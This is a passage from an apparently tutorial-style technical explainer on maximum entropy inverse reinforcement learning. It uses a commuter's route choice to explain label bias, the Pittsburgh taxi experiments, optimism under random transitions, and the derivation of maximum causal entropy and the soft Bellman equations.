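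$$Z_s = \sum_a e^{r(s,a)} Z_{s'}$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. For the commuter with $\theta = 0.83$, exiting at the Junction contributes 1 and staying on contributes 2.30, so $Z_{\text{Junction}} = 3.30$. At Home, the back road contributes 1 and joining the motorway contributes 2.30 × 3.30 = 7.61, so $Z_{\text{Home}} = 8.61$. This equals $Z(\theta)$, the sum over all three routes.

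Each action's share of the weight at its state is its probability:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,a)} Z_{s'}}{Z_s}$$

The commuter joins the motorway with probability 7.61/8.61 = 0.884 and stays on at the Junction with probability 2.30/3.30 = 0.697.

The *forward pass* starts at Home and multiplies these probabilities along the network. The commuter drives the first motorway mile with probability 0.884 and the second with probability 0.884 × 0.697 = 0.616. The expected total is 0.884 + 0.616 = 1.5 miles, as required. On a large network, the observer repeats both passes each time she adjusts $\theta$.

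These calculations are exact for the commute. In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) showed that the algorithm printed in the 2008 paper, which most public implementations had copied, in general only approximates the expected counts. Ziebart confirmed this to them. They published an exact version that also handles demonstrations of different lengths.

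### Three equal routes and label bias

Earlier probabilistic work in IRL had applied the exponential to single actions instead of whole paths. It used a Boltzmann policy over optimal values:

$$P(a \mid s) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the optimal value from the Bellman equation, so the driver weighs each turn as if she would drive perfectly afterwards.

Ziebart and colleagues compare the two models on a small map with three equally good routes from A to B. One route has its own road out of A, while the other two share a road and then fork. Path-level maximum entropy gives each route a probability of one third. The action-level model gives each road out of A a probability of 50% because the two roads are equally good, so the routes that share a road get 25% each. The action-level probabilities also change for the return trip from B to A, although the routes are the same.

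If motorway miles have zero reward, the commute has the same structure, with the back road as the separate route. The table adds a second case, in which both motorway routes have a reward of 0.1 and the back road has a reward of 0.

| Rewards | Model | Back road | Early exit | Full motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Path-level | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| All equal | Action-level | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
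| Motorway routes 0.1 better | Path-level | 0.312 | 0.344 | 0.344 |
| Motorway routes 0.1 better | Action-level | 0.475 | 0.262 | 0.262 |

In the last row, the worst route is the most likely one. The action-level model divides probability separately at each fork, so a route competes only with the alternatives at that fork, not with routes that branched off earlier. Routes through parts of the map with many forks get less probability than their rewards would suggest. Researchers who study sequence labelling call this *label bias*.

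In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues point out two further disadvantages of the action-level model. Its likelihood can have several peaks, so a search may stop at the wrong one. The model also isn't guaranteed to match the demonstrator's performance. If we fit it by maximum likelihood to the driver with the rota, who averages 1.5 miles, the best weight is about 1.01 and the model's expected mileage is 1.53. This error is small, but without feature matching the observer has no guarantee against larger ones.

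Transport researchers have reason to doubt that one third each is the better answer. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, explain that the 2008 model is equivalent to the *recursive logit*, which their field developed independently and published in 2013. In that model, travellers choose the best option at every junction, and the value of each option includes a random term that the modeller can't see. The model assumes these terms are independent, which is often false because real routes that overlap share unseen attributes. For instance, roadworks on the first mile of motorway would put the commuter off both the early exit and the full motorway.

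Suppose those two routes differed only in their last hundred metres. Most people would treat them as variants of one route and expect probabilities close to 50%, 25% and 25%, as the action-level model gives. The path-level model would still give the pair a combined probability of two thirds. Label bias is a defect if equal rewards should mean equal probabilities, but that requirement is questionable when routes overlap. The action-level model doesn't solve the problem either, because it discounts routes according to where they fork, not how much road they share.

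Later versions of the recursive logit allow for correlation between routes but take longer to compute. In the basic model, the backward-pass equations are linear in the weights $Z_s$, so a computer can solve them all at once. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) identifies this as a key difference from the 2008 method, which repeats the pass until the values settle. With correlated routes, the equations are no longer linear. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice models, recommends that modellers state which kind of correlation they include and how they would test it against independence.

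### Twenty-five taxi drivers

Ziebart and colleagues tested their model on GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles and over 3,000 hours of driving in 12 weeks. They fitted the GPS traces to a network of over 300,000 road segments and 900,000 turns, and divided the traces into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They trained on 20% of the rest and tested on the other 80%, or 7,403 trips.

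The 22 features cover road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. All drivers and destinations share one set of weights. Each model had to predict the route of a test trip from its start and end points.

| Model | Route overlap | Trips with at least 90% overlap | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-level, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
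| Action-level, cheapest route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Path-level maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

Route overlap is the average share of distance that the predicted and actual routes have in common. The fastest-route model estimates travel times from road speeds. Maximum margin planning, a 2006 method, looks for weights that make the demonstrated routes better than all others by a margin, and it gives no probabilities. In the fourth row, the prediction is the best route under the action-level model's weights.

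The path-level model leads on every measure, and the researchers report that its lead is statistically significant. On overlap, though, it beats the action-level model by only 1.5 percentage points, or about one point if both predict the best route under their weights. Learning the weights brings a larger gain, since either model beats the fastest route by about five points or more. The two models differ more in log-probability. If the logarithms are natural, the path-level model gave the actual routes about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-level model did, as a geometric average. The paper is inconsistent about which trips this column covers, because the table's caption refers to withheld trips and the text to the training set.

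The researchers fitted the model by maximising the probability of the demonstrated routes within a fixed class of "reasonably good paths" rather than among all possible paths. This saved time and limited the number of loops. They do not specify whether they used the same class to compute the log-probabilities. If they did, the path-level model had an advantage because fewer routes shared the probability.

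The restriction matters even more when interpreting the weights. Suppose an observer drops the back road from the list as an unreasonable way to work. Only the early exit and the full motorway remain, so a driver who averages 1.5 miles must take each equally often. Her multiplier falls from 0.83 to zero, and she now appears indifferent to motorways instead of appearing to like them. Zimmermann and Frejinger describe how modellers generate a list of plausible routes using one set of costs and then use that list to estimate a different set. Without a correction, the estimates may not approach the true values, however many trips the modellers collect.

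Later tests broadly support the path-level model for predicting routes. In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the trips and added information such as the time of day and traffic reports. Overlap rose to 82.6%, against 72.5% for the fastest route. They changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them. The comparison also left out the action-level model.

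They also used Bayes' theorem to guess a driver's destination from the first part of her trip. After 10% of the trip, the guess was off by 6.7 km on average, compared with 7.7 km for Predestination, an earlier system that assumes drivers take efficient routes. After 60% and 80% of the trip, Predestination was slightly more accurate.

Snoswell and colleagues repeated the route-prediction test with taxis in Porto, Portugal, using 13,551 trips for training and 5,808 for testing. Their exact algorithm predicted routes better than always choosing the shortest route. The 2008 algorithm and a model with random weights both did far worse than the shortest-route rule. Since the exact and 2008 algorithms are meant to fit the same path-level formula, this is evidence against the 2008 algorithm's approximate calculation rather than the formula.

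These tests could compare predictions but could not check the inferred rewards, because nobody had an independent measure of how much each driver disliked a left turn or a local road. The Pittsburgh model produced costs in seconds, including a fixed 1.4 seconds per road segment. But the researchers set those units by fixing interstate driving at 65 miles per hour, and they describe the fixed cost as a way to penalise routes made up of many short roads.

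Pooling the drivers makes the weights even harder to interpret. In the same team's survey of 21 students, at most eight agreed on the best route for a familiar trip, and 15 changed their choice with the time of day or the weather. Suppose one commuter always takes the back road and another always takes the full motorway. Together they average one mile of motorway, so the path-level model assigns them a weight of zero, even though neither driver is indifferent to motorways. It also predicts that they will take the early exit a third of the time, when in fact they never do.

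## When outcomes are random: what the path-level formula gets wrong

On the commuter's map, every action has only one possible result, so her path depends only on her choices. When results are uncertain, her path also depends on luck. If police close the motorway entrance one morning in ten, a trip down the back road may mean that she chose the back road or that she tried to join the motorway and couldn't.

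Maximising the entropy of whole paths then favours uncertainty for its own sake. Suppose a driver has two equally good ways to work. One is a single road. On the other, a traffic officer sends each car at random down one of a hundred equivalent side streets. That makes 101 paths with equal rewards, and the distribution with the most entropy gives them equal probabilities, so the driver picks the officer's route 99% of the time. Gleave and Toyer trace this bias to the way path entropy divides into two sums. From a fixed starting state,

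$$H(\text{path}) = \sum_t H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t) + \sum_t H(A_t \mid S_t)$$

The first sum is the uncertainty of outcomes and the second is the uncertainty of actions. A model can raise the first sum by assigning more probability to actions with unpredictable results, but the observer learns nothing from this about what the driver wants.

### Settling the luck in advance

Ziebart and colleagues dealt with random transitions in 2008 by imagining that all the luck is settled beforehand. An *outcome sample* $o$ lists the next state for every action in every state. Given $o$, nothing is uncertain any more, so the exponential formula applies to the paths that fit $o$. The probability of a path is then an average over samples:

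$$P(\tau \mid \theta) = \sum_{o \text{ that fit } \tau} P(o)\, \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta, o)}$$

This sum is usually too long to compute. With thirty uncertain actions and two possible results for each, there are over a billion samples, and each has its own normalising constant. The 2008 paper therefore assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the constant is the same for every sample. It then comes out of the sum, which leaves

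$$P(\tau \mid \theta) \approx \frac{e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

A single choice shows how rough this approximation can be. A safe action gives a reward of 0, and a gamble gives +3 or −5 with equal chance. The normalising constant is $1 + e^{3} \approx 21.1$ if the gamble would win and $1 + e^{-5} \approx 1.007$ if it would lose. The approximation treats these constants as equal, although they differ by a factor of 21. It gives the safe action a weight of 1, the winning path $\tfrac12 e^3 \approx 10.04$ and the losing path $\tfrac12 e^{-5} \approx 0.003$. The driver therefore gambles with probability 10.05/11.05 = 0.91, and the gamble wins with probability 0.9997 instead of 0.5. If the driver weighed the gamble by its expected reward of −1, the same exponential rule would give it a probability of $e^{-1}/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.27$.

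The full sum over samples gives a better result, but still a poor one. It gives the gamble a probability of 0.48, and 99% of gambles win, even though each sample comes up half the time. This happens because the model fixes the random outcomes first and lets the choices depend on them, so the driver chooses as if she knew which sample had come up. The error is therefore present before the approximation is made.

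The three formulas nearly agree when the rewards are small. If the gamble's reward is either +0.3 or −0.5, the probability of choosing it is 0.49 under the approximate formula and 0.48 under both the full sum and the expected-reward rule.

### The same formula without the approximation

In 2009, Ziebart and colleagues called their 2008 treatment approximate and proposed maximising the entropy of paths relative to the distribution that the transitions produce without control. Snoswell and colleagues showed that an objective of this kind gives exactly the 2008 formula.

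They minimise the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, $\sum_\tau p(\tau) \log (p(\tau)/q(\tau))$, which is another name for the relative entropy that handled the fork around the pond. If both distributions sum to 1, this is the average extra log-loss of a forecaster who announces $q$ when the truth is $p$. Here the starting distribution contains only the environment's part of each path, $q(\tau) = P(s_0)\prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Its values need not sum to 1, because it leaves out the action probabilities, but this doesn't affect where the minimum lies. With one multiplier for feature matching and another for the total probability, setting the derivative with respect to $p(\tau)$ to zero gives

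$$\log p(\tau) - \log q(\tau) + 1 - \theta \cdot f_\tau - \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p(\tau) = \frac{q(\tau)\, e^{\theta \cdot f_\tau}}{Z(\theta)}$$

This needs no outcome samples and no assumption about normalising constants. When transitions are deterministic, $q$ is 1 for every path and the problem reduces to ordinary maximum entropy.

The derivation also removes the bias towards the traffic officer. Each side street now has a weight of 1/100, so the hundred side streets have the same total weight as the single road, and each route gets a probability of one half. But the gamble's probability is still 0.91, because the formula is the same as before. Snoswell and colleagues suggest interpreting the distribution as a policy that may vary over time. That works when outcomes aren't random, but it fails for the gamble because no policy can make a fair gamble win 99.97% of the time.

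They prove that the 2008 algorithm and a 2010 revision only approximate the expected counts. Their proof uses an environment in which every state, including the first, is uniformly random, whatever the driver does. In this environment, both algorithms compute equal expected counts for all states, but the path-level formula gives higher expected counts for high-reward states.

The algorithms use the path-level formula in their backward pass to find the action probabilities, then apply the true transition probabilities in their forward pass. Their results are therefore incorrect for the formula but correct for the environment, where any driver would visit all states equally often. The exact algorithm uses the formula throughout, including its altered transition probabilities.

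Computing the formula exactly still helped in a test on FrozenLake, a standard 16-state grid where moves often go in an unintended direction. Snoswell and colleagues gave each algorithm 50 demonstrations and measured how much value the best policy for the inferred reward would lose under the true reward, summed over states. The average loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for its revision. This is good evidence that an observer who uses the formula should compute it exactly. The test didn't include a model that leaves the outcome probabilities unchanged, so it provides little evidence about whether to use the formula at all.

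### Optimism about outcomes

To see where the optimism enters, write $V(s) = \log Z_s$ for the soft value of a state, where $Z_s$ is the weight from the backward pass. With random outcomes, the path-level formula gives an action the value

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \log \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{V(s')}$$

A driver who cares about the average would use $r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$ instead, so the formula has $\log \mathbb{E}[e^V]$ where she would have $\mathbb{E}[V]$. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, $\mathbb{E}[e^V] \ge e^{\mathbb{E}[V]}$ by Jensen's inequality, and taking logarithms shows that the formula's term is never smaller than hers. The two are equal only if every possible next state has the same value.

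When outcomes differ little, the path-level value exceeds the expected value by about half the variance of the outcomes. The gap is much larger when one outcome is far better than the others, because that outcome dominates the sum. The gamble's value is 2.31 under the path-level formula and −1 on average. Making the loss a million times worse would lower the gamble's probability by only 0.00003, since the losing path already has almost no weight. The formula overvalues unlikely large rewards for the same reason. A free lottery ticket that pays 10 with probability 1/1000 has an expected value of 0.01 but a path-level value of 3.1, so under the model the driver accepts it 96% of the time.

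Gleave and Toyer explain this by moving the transition probabilities into the exponent, where each one adds $\log P(s' \mid s,a)$ to the path's reward. An unlikely outcome then only reduces the path's reward, by 0.69 for an even chance and 6.9 for a one-in-a-thousand chance, and any reward larger than this penalty outweighs it. In reality, no policy can give a path a higher probability than its least likely transition. The gamble can't be won more than half the time, but the formula gives winning a probability of 0.91.

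Their example, simplified from Ziebart's doctoral thesis, is an agent that can take a long, certain path to a goal or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a bad state. The goal is worth 1 and the bad state −100, so the shortcut is worth −49.5 on average. Under the path-level formula it is worth 1 − 0.69 = 0.31, because the bad state hardly counts. If the agent collects the goal's reward once, on arrival, the certain path is worth the discount factor $\gamma$, because the reward comes one step later. When $\gamma$ is below 0.31, the formula makes the agent more likely to take the shortcut.

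The formula does have a computational advantage. Its backward pass,

$$Z_s = \sum_a e^{r(s,a)} \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, Z_{s'}$$

remains linear in the weights, as it was on a map without chance. Averaging $V$ instead of $e^V$ makes the equations nonlinear. The recursion that Ziebart and colleagues proposed in 2009 does average inside the exponent, although the printed version has $Z$ where it needs $\log Z$ to agree with their earlier recursion when outcomes are certain.

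### The same optimism in control as inference

Researchers who design controllers derived the same formula in a different way. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, reviews an approach that treats choosing actions as an inference problem. The designer subtracts a constant from the rewards so that none is positive, then labels each step of a path "optimal" with probability $e^{r(s,a)}$. The designer then infers which actions are likely, given that every step was optimal. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of a path under this condition is proportional to its transition probabilities times the exponential of its total reward, as in the path-level formula.

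For the gamble, subtracting 3 makes the rewards −3 for the safe action, 0 for a win and −8 for a loss. If drivers choose by tossing a coin on two million trips, about 49,800 of the million safe trips count as optimal, along with all 500,000 wins and about 170 of the 500,000 losses. Among the optimal trips, 91% involved the gamble, and nearly all of those gambles won. This correctly describes the trips that turned out well, but it is bad advice for a driver who has yet to choose, because half of all gambles lose.

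Levine attributes the problem to an assumption that the agent controls outcomes as well as actions, with a penalty for departing from the true odds. He instead holds the transitions and the starting state at their true probabilities and lets only the policy vary. The best policy is then the one whose distribution of paths is closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the distribution of paths given optimality. The transition terms cancel, so this policy maximises the expected reward plus the entropy of the actions. This replaces $\log \mathbb{E}[e^V]$ with $\mathbb{E}[V]$ and gives the gamble a probability of 0.27. Maximum causal entropy, which IRL researchers introduced in 2010, also holds the transitions at their true probabilities.

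### A setting for risk

Levine's diagnosis is not the only way to read the 0.91. In 2024, Ito and Kashima, in *Risk-Sensitive Control as Inference with Rényi Divergence*, worked out what the action probabilities optimise when the agent has no influence over outcomes at all. They replaced the Kullback-Leibler divergence with a broader family that has an adjustable parameter $\eta$, and kept the transitions fixed. In terms of rewards, the uncertain future then has the value

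$$-\frac{1}{\eta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\eta V}\big]$$

As $\eta$ approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary average. Positive values make the agent avoid risk and negative values make it seek risk. As $\eta$ approaches −1, the policy approaches the one from the path-level formula. For the gamble, the results are:

| $\eta$ | Value of the gamble | Probability of gambling |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (path-level formula) | 2.31 | 0.91 |
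| −0.5 | 1.65 | 0.84 |
| 0 (expected value) | −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | −3.65 | 0.025 |
| 1 | −4.31 | 0.013 |

So a driver who gambles 91% of the time may think she can influence the odds, or she may know the odds and like risk. Ito and Kashima also prove that when outcomes are certain, the same policy is optimal for every $\eta$ they consider. An observer who has watched a driver only on maps where outcomes are certain therefore has no evidence about which row of the table describes her.

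Granados, Ebrahimi and Pacheco (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Actor-Critic*, use the altered odds deliberately. Their algorithm learns a second, distorted model of the environment, in which an outcome's probability is proportional to its true probability times the exponential of its value. A risk parameter sets how far the model departs from the true one and in which direction. In one example, an agent chooses between a certain reward of 1, a 50% chance of 4 and a 10% chance of 10. The 50% chance of 4 has the highest average, but a sufficiently risk-seeking agent prefers the 10% chance of 10, and a sufficiently risk-averse one takes the certain 1. They also cite evidence that Levine's remedy of fixing the transitions can produce policies that are too random.

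A designer can therefore choose how optimistic to be about outcomes, but an observer in IRL has to match this setting to the demonstrator's attitude to risk. The path-level formula fixes the setting at −1, whatever the demonstrator's behaviour.

### Reading luck as preference

Applying the path-level formula to random outcomes also distorts the inferred reward. Suppose the demonstrator values a win at +3 and a loss at −5, weighs expected reward, and so gambles 27% of the time. Half her gambles win. An observer who counts wins and losses as two separate features can fit the formula to this behaviour perfectly, with a multiplier of −1 for each. The observer would conclude that the demonstrator mildly dislikes gambling and doesn't care whether she wins. Under the formula, a demonstrator who preferred winning to losing would win more often than the true odds allow, but this one won only as often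 as the odds predict.

A model based on expected reward can't recover the two values from this choice either, only their average, −1. But the pairs it allows include +3 and −5, which the path-level formula rules out.

The FrozenLake results may show the same effect. The demonstrators followed an optimal policy, but bad luck kept them from the goal in about 18% of runs. Snoswell and colleagues found that their exact algorithm's error levelled off above zero however many demonstrations it received, but fell to zero once they removed the failed runs. We would expect this pattern from a formula that treats failures as partly chosen, though they did not test this explanation.

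The formula is still reasonable to use when the observer's odds are open to revision. It is an *information projection*, the distribution closest to a starting one among all those that match the known averages. Suppose the observer has guessed that police close the motorway entrance one morning in ten. Under that guess, no policy can average more than 1.8 miles of motorway. If the driver averages 1.9 over many mornings, the guess is probably wrong and should be revised. The projection revises it, but it cuts the closure rate to less than one in a thousand when any rate up to one in twenty could fit.

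An observer who already knows the odds, as with a fair coin or a well-documented road closure, throws information away by re-estimating them. Under Jaynes's principle, she should use everything she knows. The Kullback-Leibler derivation uses the transition probabilities only as a starting point, and the fitted distribution can depart from them if that helps match the feature counts. Known odds should instead be a constraint, so that the observer compares only distributions that some policy could produce.

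## 2010: maximum causal entropy and the derivation of the soft Bellman equations

Two years after the path-level formulation, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, held the transitions at their known probabilities and maximised only the uncertainty in the demonstrator's choices. This gives a Boltzmann policy over soft values, which the observer computes with the soft Bellman equations. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, described the general task as estimating an unknown process (in IRL, the demonstrator) from its interactions with a known one (the environment).

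### Conditioning on what the driver knows

Suppose police close the motorway entrance one morning in ten, and the driver finds out only when she gets there. Her decision at Home can't depend on whether the entrance is open. The ordinary conditional probability of her actions given the states ignores this, because it conditions every action on the whole sequence of states, including later ones:

$$P(A \mid S) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(A_t \mid S_{0:T},\, A_{0:t-1})$$

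Here $S_{0:T}$ means all the states from the first to the last, and $A_{0:t-1}$ means the actions before time $t$. The *causally conditioned probability*, which comes from the information theory of signals with feedback, stops at the present state:

$$P(A \,\|\, S) = \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} P(A_t \mid S_{0:t},\, A_{0:t-1})$$

The environment's part of the path probability, $P(S \,\|\, A)$, has the same form. It is the probability of the starting state times all the transition probabilities. The probability of a path is then $P(A \,\|\, S)\, P(S \,\|\, A)$. The observer knows $P(S \,\|\, A)$ and has to estimate $P(A \,\|\, S)$, which is the demonstrator's policy.

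*Causal entropy* is the average of $-\log P(A \,\|\, S)$, or equivalently the sum of the uncertainties about each action at the moment of choice:

$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(A \,\|\, S)\big] = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} H(A_t \mid S_{0:t},\, A_{0:t-1})$$

Suppose the driver tosses a fair coin at Home to decide whether to try the motorway, and always exits early if she reaches the Junction. The causal entropy is 0.693, the entropy of the coin toss. The entropy of her actions given all the states is only 0.168, because an observer who sees her at the Junction knows that she tried to join, and one who sees her go straight from Home to Work can be 91% sure that she chose the back road. The entropy of the whole path is 0.856, because it also includes uncertainty about the police. Ziebart and colleagues note that causal entropy is never smaller than the entropy given all the states, since knowing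 later states can only reduce uncertainty.

By the chain rule, path entropy is the uncertainty of actions plus the uncertainty of outcomes. The uncertainty of actions is the causal entropy, so from a fixed starting state

$$H(\text{path}) = H(A \,\|\, S) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} H(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$$

The driver tries to join on half her mornings, and the uncertainty about the closure is 0.325 for each attempt, so the last term is 0.163 and the total is 0.693 + 0.163 = 0.856. Causal entropy omits this term, which removes the bias towards the traffic officer's route.

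Gleave and Toyer multiply the entropy of the action at time $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so later choices count for less, as later rewards do. The chain rule holds exactly only when $\gamma$ is 1, because the discounted sum is not the entropy of a distribution over paths.

### The same answer from a Kullback-Leibler problem

The Kullback-Leibler derivation of the 2008 formula started from $q(\tau)$, the environment's part of each path, and let the fitted distribution depart from it. Now restrict the comparison to distributions that some policy could produce, $p_\pi(\tau) = q(\tau)\prod_t \pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)$. The environment's part cancels in the ratio:

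$$\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau) \log\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{q(\tau)} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_t(A_t \mid S_t)\Big] = -H(A \,\|\, S)$$

Minimising the divergence is therefore the same as maximising causal entropy. The two formulations have the same objective and feature matching, and differ only in whether the observer may revise the odds.

If every state offers the same number of actions, the entropy of each choice is a constant minus its divergence from a uniformly random choice. The solution can therefore also be described as the policy closest to uniformly random that matches the counts. *Weighted Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states the reverse problem, in which an agent maximises its expected reward subject to a limit on its average divergence from random behaviour. The agent must choose at random if the limit is zero and can choose optimally if there is no limit.

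### The derivation in six steps

The derivation assumes that each path has $T$ decisions, that the observer knows the transition probabilities, and that a path's features are the sum of the features at each step. For simplicity, it also assumes $\gamma = 1$. The unknowns are the action probabilities $\pi_t(a \mid s)$, which may depend on the time $t$ because a demonstrator with one decision left may choose differently from one with ten.

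Step 1 is the constrained problem. The observer solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log \pi_t(A_t \mid S_t)\Big]$$

subject to feature matching and to the requirement that probabilities sum to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \phi(S_t, A_t)\Big] = \tilde f, \qquad \sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s) = 1 \;\text{ for every } s \text{ and } t$$

Step 2 is the Lagrangian. Feature matching gets the multiplier $\theta$, and each sum of probabilities gets its own multiplier $\mu_t(s)$:

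$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \big(\theta\cdot\phi(S_t,A_t) - \log \pi_t(A_t \mid S_t)\big)\Big] - \theta\cdot\tilde f + \sum_{t,s} \mu_t(s)\Big(\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s) - 1\Big)$$

Step 3 is the derivative with respect to one action probability. Let $\rho_t(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at time $t$, which depends only on earlier choices. Collect everything that follows the present action in

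$$G_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T-1} \big(\theta\cdot\phi(S_k,A_k) - \log\pi_k(A_k \mid S_k)\big) \,\Big|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\Big]$$

which depends only on later choices. The part of $\mathcal{L}$ that involves the choice in state $s$ at time $t$ is then, apart from a constant,

$$\rho_t(s)\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\big(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a) - \log\pi_t(a \mid s) + G_t(s,a)\big) + \mu_t(s)\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)$$

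Differentiating with respect to $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\rho_t(s)\big(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a) - \log\pi_t(a \mid s) - 1 + G_t(s,a)\big) + \mu_t(s) = 0$$

Step 4 is the exponential form. Dividing by $\rho_t(s)$ and solving for the logarithm leaves two terms, $-1$ and $\mu_t(s)/\rho_t(s)$, that are the same for every action in the state. They only make the probabilities sum to 1, so

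$$\pi_t(a \mid s) \propto \exp\Big\{\theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k>t}\theta\cdot\phi(S_k,A_k)\,\Big|\,s,a\Big] + \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_{k>t}\log\pi_k(A_k \mid S_k)\,\Big|\,s,a\Big]\Big\}$$

The exponent contains the immediate reward, the expected future reward and the expected future entropy. The entropy term gives more probability to an action that leaves more choices open, even if those choices bring no extra reward. If motorway miles have zero reward for the commuter, joining the motorway still leads to a two-way choice with an entropy of $\log 2$. Joining therefore has twice the weight of the back road and a probability of 2/3, which agrees with a probability of 1/3 for each of the three routes.

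Step 5 is the substitution that turns this formula into a recursion. Call the exponent $Q_t(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + G_t(s,a)$ and let $V_t(s)$ be the logarithm of the sum of $e^{Q_t(s,a)}$ over actions. Then $\pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$, and minus the logarithm of the next action's probability is $V_{t+1} - Q_{t+1}$. The reward at the next step plus everything after it is $Q_{t+1}$, so

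$$G_t(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_{t+1}(S',A') + V_{t+1}(S') - Q_{t+1}(S',A')\big] = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

The $Q$ terms cancel, and what remains are the soft Bellman equations:

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s')$$

$$V_t(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}, \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = e^{Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)}$$

The recursion starts at the end of the path, where $V_T = 0$. A discount factor $\gamma$, if used, multiplies the sum over next states. These equations replace the ordinary Bellman equation's maximum over actions with a log-sum-exp. They use the expected value of the next state, $\mathbb{E}[V]$, whereas the path-level formula used $\log\mathbb{E}[e^V]$, which overvalued actions that might have lucky outcomes. When every action's outcome is deterministic, the two expressions are equal and the policy reproduces the 2008 distribution over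 paths.

Ziebart and colleagues allowed each action to depend on the whole history. The history does not appear in their solution because the transitions and features depend only on the current state and action.

Step 6 finds $\theta$. Putting the policy back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the multiplier alone,

$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[V_0(S_0)] - \theta\cdot\tilde f$$

The observer minimises this function, whose gradient is the model's expected feature counts minus the demonstrator's. The search therefore works as it did for the die and for whole paths. Gleave and Toyer show that maximum likelihood follows the same gradient if transitions occur in the demonstrations exactly as often as their true probabilities imply. A small sample rarely satisfies this condition. For example, if the entrance happens to stay open on all ten mornings of a study, matching the raw mileage and maximising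 the likelihood of the driver's choices can give different multipliers.

Gleave and Toyer think the resemblance to the Bellman equation makes it "(somewhat) justified" to interpret $\theta$ as reward weights. Like the 2008 derivation, this one doesn't depend on that interpretation.

### When no finite multiplier fits

Step 3 takes the logarithm of every action probability, and step 4 divides by the probability of reaching the state, so these probabilities must be positive. Ziebart and colleagues therefore require that some policy achieve the demonstrator's feature counts and that the distribution have full support, meaning that every action has a positive probability. If a policy with full support matches the counts, the constrained problem and its Lagrangian have the same solution.

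Suppose the driver takes the full motorway on ten mornings and the entrance happens to be open each time. She averages 2 miles, but the entrance is closed one morning in ten, so no policy has an expected distance above 1.8 miles and the first condition fails. The observer can fix this by calculating the expected distance from the driver's choices and the known odds of closure, instead of averaging the sampled outcomes. She chose to join and stay on every time, which gives an expected 1.8 miles.

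A policy can now achieve the counts, but only by never taking the back road and never exiting early. Full support therefore fails, and $\theta$ grows without limit, as it does for any average at the edge of its possible range. On the map without closures, the model gives the full motorway a probability of 0.67 at $\theta = 1$, 0.993 at $\theta = 5$ and 0.99995 at $\theta = 10$. The fit keeps improving, but the observer learns nothing about how much the driver likes motorways.

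Demonstrations without any variation don't always make a multiplier diverge. A driver who exits early every morning is just as consistent, but her average of one mile lies in the middle of the possible range, so her multiplier is zero. More features make a diverging multiplier more likely. If the observer adds a feature that counts early exits, this driver's averages also lie at an edge of the possible range, because only exiting early every morning produces averages of one mile and one early exit.

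Ziebart and colleagues suggest a small tolerance, the same fix as for the die. For the driver who takes the full motorway every morning on the map without closures, a tolerance of 0.1 miles gives a multiplier of 2.38, and a tolerance of 0.01 miles gives 4.61. Both multipliers are finite, but the observer's choice of tolerance determines them.

### Two correct answers about convexity

A maximisation problem is convex if its objective is concave and any weighted average of two permitted solutions is also permitted. Every local maximum is then a global maximum. Ziebart and colleagues treat the maximum causal entropy problem as convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it "is not convex in general". They disagree because they describe the same policies with different variables.

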